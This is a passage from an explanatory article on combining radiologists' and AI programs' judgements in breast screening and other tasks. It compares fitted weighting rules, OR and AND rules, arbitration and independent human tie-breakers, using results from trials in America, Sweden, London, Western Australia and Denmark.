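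| AI confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Both readers' confidence | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| Both readers' confidence and an error model | 93.3% | 74.8% |

The AI's confidence helped most, probably because the networks gave a probability for each of the 16 labels, while people rated only the label they chose. Human confidence helped about as much as the error model and is much easier to get. A clinic can ask its radiologists for a confidence rating with each reading, whereas an error model requires past cases with known answers.

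### Learning the weights by regression

Fitting the full model is slow. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replace it with logistic regression:

log-odds of "yes" = constant + human weight × human confidence + AI weight × AI confidence

Confidence counts as positive for a "yes" and negative for a "no". The regression estimates the constant and the weights from past cases, and each additional reader adds one term. The regression took seconds on an ordinary computer, compared with 12 to 13 days for a version of the model by Steyvers and colleagues, and was at least as accurate.

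Yáñez and colleagues tested the regression by combining judgements from neuroscientists and three versions of Llama 2, a 2023 language model from Meta. The task was to pick which of two versions of a study's abstract had the real results. The experts gave 503 judgements on 100 abstracts. For each abstract, the researchers fitted the weights on the other 99. Adding a human improved every combination of AI models, even though the models were more accurate than the experts.

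This result depended on confidence. When the researchers gave every judgement the same confidence, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams of AI models. The experts were right 63% of the time when their confidence was low and 82% when it was high.

On the most distorted photographs used by Steyvers and colleagues, teams of people and networks did equally well with or without confidence, while teams of networks alone did better without it. This seems to conflict with the table above, where confidence helped. One possible reason is that the regression reduces each network's judgement to a single signed confidence, while the fuller model uses the probabilities of all 16 labels. A clinic can fit the regression with and without confidence and see which version does better on cases it set aside.

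Regression can still fail if its form doesn't suit the readers. This regression adds up separate contributions from the two readers, so if it were fitted to the original 35 cases, it would give the discordant cases a 59% chance of being positive and get only 27 of the 35 right. Adding an interaction term, which lets the effect of one reader's score depend on the other's, would get all 35 right. Interaction terms did not improve the results on the abstracts and expert judgements, so Yáñez and colleagues kept the simpler form. The 35 cases are an extreme example built to break the usual rules, but they show why it is worth checking a fitted rule's performance in each of the four cells.

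### A rule fitted in America and tested in Sweden

The largest test of a fitted rule in breast screening came from the DREAM challenge, an open competition to build AI for mammograms. In *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*, Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020) fitted a logistic regression to 100,974 American examinations. Its inputs were the AI scores from the eight best entries and the radiologist's decision, coded as 1 for recall and 0 for no recall. They then tested the rule on 43,257 other American examinations and 166,578 Swedish ones.

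| Human reading | Sensitivity, human and combined | Specificity, human alone | Specificity, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American radiologist | 85.9% | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| One Swedish radiologist | 77.1% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Consensus of two Swedish radiologists | 83.9% | 98.5% | 98.1% |

When the rule combined the AI programs with one Swedish radiologist's reading, false alarms fell from 33 to 15 per 1,000 healthy examinations, with no loss of sensitivity. The AI programs alone were much weaker than the radiologists, and at the same sensitivity as the radiologists, all eight together had a specificity of 76.1% in America and 92.5% in Sweden. The rule therefore did better than either the radiologist or the AI alone in Sweden, which had supplied none of the data used to fit it.

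The rule didn't improve on the Swedish consensus. Schaffter and colleagues think this is because the regression had learned how much weight to give a single American radiologist's decision. A decision agreed on by two Swedish radiologists is more reliable and deserves more weight. A rule fitted to consensus decisions might have done better, but the researchers didn't test one.

Only the weights carried over from America to Sweden. The researchers set the threshold separately for each group so that the sensitivity matched that of the human reading. A Swedish clinic using the rule would still have needed Swedish cases to choose its threshold.

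### Weighing doctors and AI models in a group

Diagnosis often has hundreds of possible answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined ranked lists of diagnoses for 2,133 written case descriptions. Doctors on an online platform had supplied about 40,000 lists, and five language models from 2023 and 2024 each supplied one list per case.

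Each diagnosis on a source's list scores that source's weight divided by the diagnosis's rank, and the combined answer ranks diagnoses by their total score. Suppose the AI's weight is 0.6 and the doctor's is 0.4. The AI lists pneumonia first and a blood clot second, and the doctor lists only a blood clot. Pneumonia scores 0.6 and the blood clot scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the combined answer ranks the blood clot first.

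Zöller and colleagues learned the weights on one fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest, repeating this with different splits. Each AI model had its own weight, but all doctors shared one, because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. The five models together did better than 85% of the doctors, yet adding one doctor still improved the result. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor had included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. The best models are now far ahead of these five, so they probably miss fewer diagnoses and leave less for a doctor to add. Another limit, noted in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, is that the study used written descriptions and no real patients.

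### How many past cases a clinic needs

The studies needed very different amounts of data:

| Study | What the researchers fitted | Labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Kerrigan and colleagues | The human's error rates and one calibration number for the AI | As few as 10 images |
| Yáñez and colleagues | A constant and one weight per reader | 99 abstracts |
| Zöller and colleagues | One weight for all doctors and one for each AI model | About 427 case descriptions |
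| Schaffter and colleagues | Weights for the radiologist and eight AI programs | 100,974 examinations, with cancer in 669 women |

A screening clinic can't rely on the smaller figures. Ten mammograms will usually include no cancers, so the clinic couldn't use them to estimate how often cancers are missed. To estimate a sensitivity near 0.80 to within 8 percentage points, the clinic needs about 96 people with cancer. At a prevalence of 1%, that means about 9,600 people with known outcomes.

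Measuring how the two readers' errors overlap takes far more cases. With the example readers and independent errors, 16 in every 10,000 people are ill and flagged only by the AI. The clinic would need about 100 such people to estimate to within 20% the number of false alarms per extra case found, which means following 62,500 people. If the readers share most of their misses, and only 5 in 10,000 people are ill and flagged only by the AI, it would have to follow 200,000. The clinic also needs reliable outcomes for everyone it follows, including those whom both readers cleared.

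Few clinics have that many cases. A smaller clinic could take its weights from a larger programme and use its own cases only to set the threshold, much as the researchers did in Sweden. This would be reasonable if its radiologists work similarly to those in the larger programme.

### When the AI, the readers or the patients change

A rule fitted to past cases may no longer be the best choice once one of the readers changes. Suppose a software update raises the example AI's false-alarm rate from 10% to 15% and leaves its sensitivity at 0.80. Among people whom only the AI flags, there would then be 88 healthy people for each ill one, up from 59. A clinic that considers a miss as bad as 70 false alarms would do better with OR before the update and with the human reading alone after it, unless it can raise the AI's threshold.

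Changes to the AI are the easiest to handle. The clinic can run the new version on stored images and refit the rule using the old human readings and outcomes. With the method by Kerrigan and colleagues, it may only need to recalibrate the AI, because the human's error rates are a separate part of the formula. A change in the human readers is harder, because the clinic has no readings of the old images by the new radiologists. The old readings also no longer reflect how the radiologists read if the rule leads them to shift their thresholds.

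A rule can work less well when the cases change, even if both readers stay the same. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted weights for human and AI forecasts on some topics and tested them on a topic left out of the fitting. It concludes that the relationship between human and AI forecasts can shift "in ways that are difficult to anticipate".

The same study suggests using the slope of the human's forecasts against the AI's as a warning sign, since it can be calculated without knowing the outcomes. The slope is how much the human's forecast tends to rise when the AI's rises by a given amount. On ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, large shifts in this slope sometimes coincided with changes in how well the weights carried over. A clinic could track a similar figure every month, although a steady slope wouldn't prove that the rule still works.

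Another approach is to keep updating the weights. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) tests this with five AI models and no humans. Halfway through a run of 1,000 cases, the data changed suddenly and one model became much less accurate. A method that used only the latest 50 cases soon moved weight from that model to two others that still worked well. Correcting the weights this quickly depends on learning the outcomes quickly. In screening with a cancer prevalence of 1%, a window of 50 cases would contain a cancer only about 40% of the time, and if both readers missed it, the clinic might not find out for a year or more.

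## Fixed rules compared with a further human look

A fixed rule treats all disagreements of the same kind alike, whereas an arbitrator can look at each image again, recall some of the women and clear the rest. Arbitration could therefore in principle outperform every fixed rule, if the arbitrator can tell correct flags from false ones well enough. The amount of extra work depends on how often the readers disagree.

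Marinovich and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation*, studied 108,970 consecutive screens from Western Australia. In 20,120 of them (18.5%), the radiologist and the AI disagreed but nobody had arbitrated the case. The OR rule would recall all of these women, and the AND rule would recall none. The programme actually recalled 3.38%, or about 3,700 women, so OR would recall more than five times as many from these cases alone.

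To estimate what arbitration would do, the researchers simulated it 1,000 times. Each run gave each of these screens a random number and compared it with a recall threshold, which depended on whether the woman had a cancer found at screening, an interval cancer or no cancer. With the interval-cancer threshold at 63%, for example, the simulated arbitrator recalled about 63% of women with interval cancers. Varying the thresholds showed how good an arbitrator would have to be.

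An arbitrator who recalled every woman with cancer would raise the detection rate from the existing programme's 6.97 per 1,000 to 7.30. Recalling all 20,120 women would also reach that rate, finding about 36 more cancers than the programme, but it would add at least 16,400 recalls, or roughly 450 per extra cancer. Arbitration can avoid most of those recalls, but the targets are demanding. To be 95% sure of beating the programme's detection rate, the arbitrator would have to recall every screen-detected cancer and at least 63% of the interval cancers. If the arbitrator recalled only 80% of the screen-detected cancers, that 63% would rise to 91%. To keep the recall rate from exceeding the programme's, the arbitrator would also have to clear at least 93.5% of the healthy women.

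### Arbitration at two London centres

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 mammogram readers made real arbitration decisions on stored images. The study analysed 45,602 of an initial 50,000 women from two London screening centres. One arm combined the calls of the two people who had originally read each mammogram, and the other combined the first person's call with that of an AI system from Google. Working in pairs, the readers arbitrated 8,732 cases, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. They could see the earlier calls, the AI's marks on the image and any previous mammograms.

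The study counted a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed within 39 months. This includes interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening round three years later. Nobody could have seen many of these on the first image, so all the sensitivities are low. The figures before arbitration are based on the OR rule, under which a case is positive if either reader flagged it.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
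|---|---|---|
| Human or AI positive (OR) | 65.4% | 88.2% |
| Human and AI, after arbitration | 49.2% | 96.8% |
| Either of two humans positive (OR) | 55.7% | 91.3% |
| Two humans, after arbitration | 48.0% | 96.5% |

In the AI arm, OR would have recalled 473 women with cancer. Arbitration cleared 117 of them, but it also spared about 3,860 healthy women a recall. Arbitration therefore avoided about 33 false alarms for each cancer it missed, and OR is better than arbitration only if a miss is more than about 33 times as bad as a false alarm.

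This break-even cost is probably too low. The AI had flagged 93 of the 117 women. Experts had recorded the cancer's position for 84 of the 93, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those. A recall based on a mark in the wrong place may not lead doctors to the cancer. Leaving out the same proportion of the 93 raises the break-even cost to about 50, and it would be higher if some of the tumours were too small to confirm at the time.

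The arbitrators overruled the AI on only 13 of the roughly 330 cancers that both it and the original screening had flagged. They did much worse on cancers that came to light later, overruling the AI on 28 interval cancers and 52 next-round cancers, about three-quarters of those it had flagged. They also overruled about three-quarters of its false alarms (2,307 of 3,124). So they were no better than chance at telling the AI's flags on cancers the original screening had missed from its false alarms.

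The reviewers had reasons to doubt the AI. Three-quarters of the 93 women had previous mammograms, compared with half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. The AI doesn't use earlier images, and a reviewer who sees no change since the last mammogram may well decide a flag is wrong. The AI had also put an average of 1.27 false marks on these women's images, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

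The AI arm did about as well as the human arm but didn't find cancers earlier. Arbitration kept only 12 (27%) of the 44 interval cancers that the human or the AI had flagged, compared with the 63% that Marinovich and colleagues calculated for Western Australia. The two programmes used different AI settings, so the 63% doesn't carry over exactly, but the gap is large.

AND would have recalled fewer women than arbitration did. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, AND would have recalled the about 360 women flagged by both the human and the AI. Arbitration led to about 850 recalls, and OR would have led to about 2,500.

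### Flags from an AI and flags from a colleague

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI program read the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women in 2021 and 2022. If any of the three flagged a woman, radiologists discussed her case and decided whether to recall her. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, compared how these discussions treated flags from different readers. The table uses figures from two news reports, Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

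| Who flagged the woman | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | about 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | about 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | about 480 | about 395 (82.6%) | about 135 (34.2%) |

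The discussions recalled women flagged only by a radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI. Yet 22% of the recalled women flagged only by the AI had cancer, more than six times the share among recalled women flagged only by a radiologist. The 22% applies only to the 86 women whom radiologists picked as the most suspicious of the 1,886 flagged only by the AI, so it doesn't justify a rule that recalls everyone the AI flags. OR would recall all 1,886, and if the 19 known cancers were the only ones, 1.0% of those recalls would be correct. For 22% to hold across the whole group, the 1,800 women who weren't recalled would need to have had almost 400 cancers, far more than the whole trial found.

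The true share is above 1.0%, because the women who weren't recalled had no work-up. The discussions led to the detection of the 19 cancers and to 67 false alarms, or 3 to 4 for each cancer. OR would add 1,800 recalls. If a missed cancer is as bad as 50 false alarms, more than about 35 of these women would need to have had cancer for the extra recalls to be worthwhile. Follow-up for interval cancers will help show whether that many did, but Dembrower and colleagues had not yet done it.

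A fixed rule might do better than discussion when the AI and one radiologist flag a woman but the other radiologist does not. Discussion led to recall more often for women flagged by both radiologists but not the AI than for women flagged by the AI and one radiologist, although cancer was ten times as common among recalled women in the latter group. A rule that recalled all 632 women flagged by the AI and one radiologist, and none of the 629 flagged by both radiologists but not the AI, would make 632 recalls in these two groups, compared with 604 after discussion. It would miss about 9 cancers found after discussion, but it would find more in total if at least 10 of the 388 women flagged by the AI and one radiologist but cleared after discussion had cancer.

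Dembrower and colleagues suggest that radiologists rely less on a flag from an AI than on one from a colleague. They also suggest that the AI may flag signs that are harder for a person to see. The trial can't separate these explanations because the radiologists were not comparing identical images with different labels.

The AI was still useful with human review. In the trial reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

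### Whole reading pathways in Denmark

Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, simulated a complete screening pathway on 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark. An AI program replaced the first radiologist, while the second radiologist's calls and the existing arbitration decisions stayed the same. For new disagreements, the researchers simulated an arbitrator with the same average sensitivity and specificity as the real arbitrators. Simulating these decisions avoids a problem in the simulation by Sharma and colleagues, where an AI flag could never lead to a recall if both radiologists had cleared the woman.

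Elhakim and colleagues tried two AI thresholds. The lenient one matched the first radiologist's sensitivity, and the strict one matched the first radiologist's specificity.

| Pathway, with arbitration | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recalled | Arbitrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 73.9% | 97.9% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Lenient AI and second radiologist | 76.2% | 97.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| Strict AI and second radiologist | 74.6% | 97.9% | 2.7% | 4.0% |

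With the strict threshold, the only clear change was a 38% rise in arbitrations. The lenient threshold improved sensitivity but increased recalls by 25% and arbitrations by 78%.

The table also allows a rough estimate of recall under fixed rules. The strict AI recalled 2.7% of cases and disagreed with the second radiologist on 4.0%. If the second radiologist also recalled 2.7%, OR would recall about 4.7% and AND about 0.7%. The range between the two rules is much narrower than in Western Australia, where just the disagreements that did not go to arbitration made up 18.5% of screens.

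The higher sensitivity with the lenient AI depends on the simulated arbitrator. Compared with two radiologists, this pathway found 54 fewer screen-detected cancers but 100 more interval cancers (130 instead of 30). The simulation assumed that arbitrators would accept a correct AI flag on an interval cancer about as readily as on any other cancer, but arbitrators in London rejected most such flags. If Danish arbitrators had kept only a quarter of the 130, the pathway would have found about 1,460 cancers in total, fewer than the 1,509 found by two radiologists.

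Some of the 130 would probably not have led to an earlier diagnosis. Elhakim and colleagues cite a study of interval cancers that radiologists had missed or that had shown only minimal signs. In that study, an older version of the same AI program marked the right place in only 58% of the cancers it flagged. The share was almost the same among the overruled flags in London (48 of 84).

The result also depends on which radiologist the AI replaces. In a second simulation on Danish mammograms, *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, screen reading fell by about half in every scenario, even counting arbitrations. But the second readers were more experienced and more accurate than the first readers, so replacing them was likely to reduce detection.

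### A second person as tie-breaker

An arbitrator usually knows what the human and the AI each answered. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a simpler form of review. If the first person and the AI agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides the case without seeing either answer.

If all three judge independently, the accuracy of this method is

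h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

where h is the accuracy of each person and a is the accuracy of the AI. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. With people who are right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time, the accuracy is 91.2%, and 29% of cases need a second person.

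The method is more accurate than the AI alone only if the second person is right in more of the disagreements than the AI is. In this example, the AI is right in 59% of them and the second person in 80%. But two people often make the same mistakes. Berger and colleagues model this by letting one person copy another in a set share of cases. If the second person copies the first person in half of the cases, the second person is right in only 61% of the disagreements, and the method's accuracy drops to 85.6%, barely above the AI's 85%.

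The researchers tested the method on six existing datasets, covering skin cancer (two datasets), deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts (two datasets) and predictions of whether defendants would be arrested again. The method was more accurate than a majority vote of three people in all six, by 2.3 points for rearrest and by 10.4 points for one of the skin cancer datasets. It also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. However, it was less accurate than the AI alone in every dataset. In five of the six, people agreed with each other more than with the AI, even after allowing for agreement by chance. As a result, a second person often repeated the first one's mistake, and the two outvoted an AI that was right.

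The AI's threshold determines what kind of errors this method makes. At the lowest threshold, the AI calls every case positive, so a positive call from either person is enough, which is the OR rule for two people. At the highest threshold, the AI calls every case negative, so both people must call the case positive, which is the AND rule. An organisation can use the settings in between to trade misses against false alarms without retraining anybody.

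### Why a tie-breaker beats AI advice

Many organisations use AI as an adviser. A person sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision, which adds a further human look without a second person. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with an independent tie-breaker on ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies, and spotting false headlines and fake hotel reviews.

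Tie-breaking was more accurate than advice in all ten sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The comparison isn't quite even, because tie-breaking needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while advice needs only one.

The AI was right and the first person wrong in about 21% of all cases, and the reverse was true in about 13%. The table shows how often each method gave the right answer in these disagreements. The last column and the figures for the two fixed rules are derived from the study's averages.

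| How the disagreement is settled | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person decides independently | 71% | 47% | 62% |
| First person decides after seeing the AI's answer | 34% | 80% | 52% |
| Fixed rule: follow the AI | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| Fixed rule: follow the first person | 0% | 100% | 38% |

People who received advice mostly kept their original answer. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected two-thirds of its correct advice. The tie-breaker had no earlier answer to defend and, when the AI was right, sided with it much more often.

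On average, though, the second person did no better than a rule that always follows the AI. Results differed widely between tasks. The AI's accuracy ranged from 52% on headlines to 87% on hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time. An organisation with good records could follow the AI on hotel reviews and save the cost of a second person. Without such records, a tie-breaker offers some protection against choosing the wrong reader, and unlike fitted weights, it needs no past cases.

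Explaining the AI's answer helped less than one might expect. Four of the ten sets included explanations, such as highlighted words, giving 16 comparisons. The tie-breaker was more accurate in 11 of these and about equal in 2. It was worse in 3, all on hotel reviews, where a second person was little better than chance.

The result depends heavily on the tie-breaker's skill. Berger and colleagues ranked people by skill in the five sets where the same people worked with and without advice. For the weakest third, accuracy was 17 points higher with an independent tie-breaker from the strongest third than with AI advice, but 1 point lower with a tie-breaker from the weakest third than with advice. An organisation with few experts could therefore reserve them for the disagreements.

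Most of these AI systems are several years old. Better systems will be right in a larger share of disagreements, so a tie-breaker will need to be more accurate to improve on them.

### When is the further look worth it?

The best argument for review is that a person can use information the rule doesn't have. In London, arbitrators could compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which the AI couldn't do. The AI also couldn't read 8.7% of the 50,000 women's examinations, for reasons such as breast implants or an unusual number of images. Any fixed rule needs a separate procedure for such cases.

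Accountability is another argument for a further human look. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert can be held legally and ethically responsible for a decision, and that the European AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes uses. With a human tie-breaker, at least one person has always supported the final answer, which fixed rules can't guarantee. AND would be especially hard to defend if it overruled the only human reader's decision to recall a woman who turned out to have cancer.

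Patients may also prefer a human decision. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to trust humans more when a decision has serious personal consequences. But this general preference doesn't show how patients would feel about a fixed rule in which a radiologist has already read their scan, or how much longer they would wait for a second human opinion.

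An advantage of fixed rules is that the same two calls always give the same result. Human decisions vary with the setting. In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, for example, radiologists had flagged 34% of the examinations during routine screening, but the study radiologists flagged 59% of the same examinations.

A fixed rule passes on any inconsistency in the first human reading, whereas arbitration can reduce it. At the London centre that reviewed every recall, the original readers flagged many more healthy women than at the centre that reviewed only disagreements. The specificity of two humans under OR was 88.8% at the first centre and 93.6% at the second, but after arbitration it was 96.6% and 96.4%. Readers may flag more freely when they know somebody will check, so they might become more cautious if a programme abolished arbitration.

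Review also takes a lot of time. The London study assumes that an arbitration takes about five times as long as an ordinary reading. On that basis, the 5,283 arbitrations in the AI arm would have taken as long as about 26,400 ordinary readings, more than half the time needed for the first human reading of all 45,602 women. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations on past data may underestimate this burden.

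OR would eliminate the arbitrations but send about 5,800 women for further tests instead of about 1,800. Since each visit for further tests takes much longer than reading a mammogram, OR would probably increase the total workload. AND would save time at both stages but miss more cancers.

A fixed rule also avoids the risk that reviewers will dismiss a correct AI flag because they distrust the AI. Such flags are the main way AI can find cancers earlier. Reviewers might use them better if the AI used earlier images and made fewer false marks, or if reviewers later learned which flags had been right. The London study also raises the possibility of recalling women without further review when the AI is very confident. This would apply the OR rule to the highest AI scores and leave other disagreements to people.
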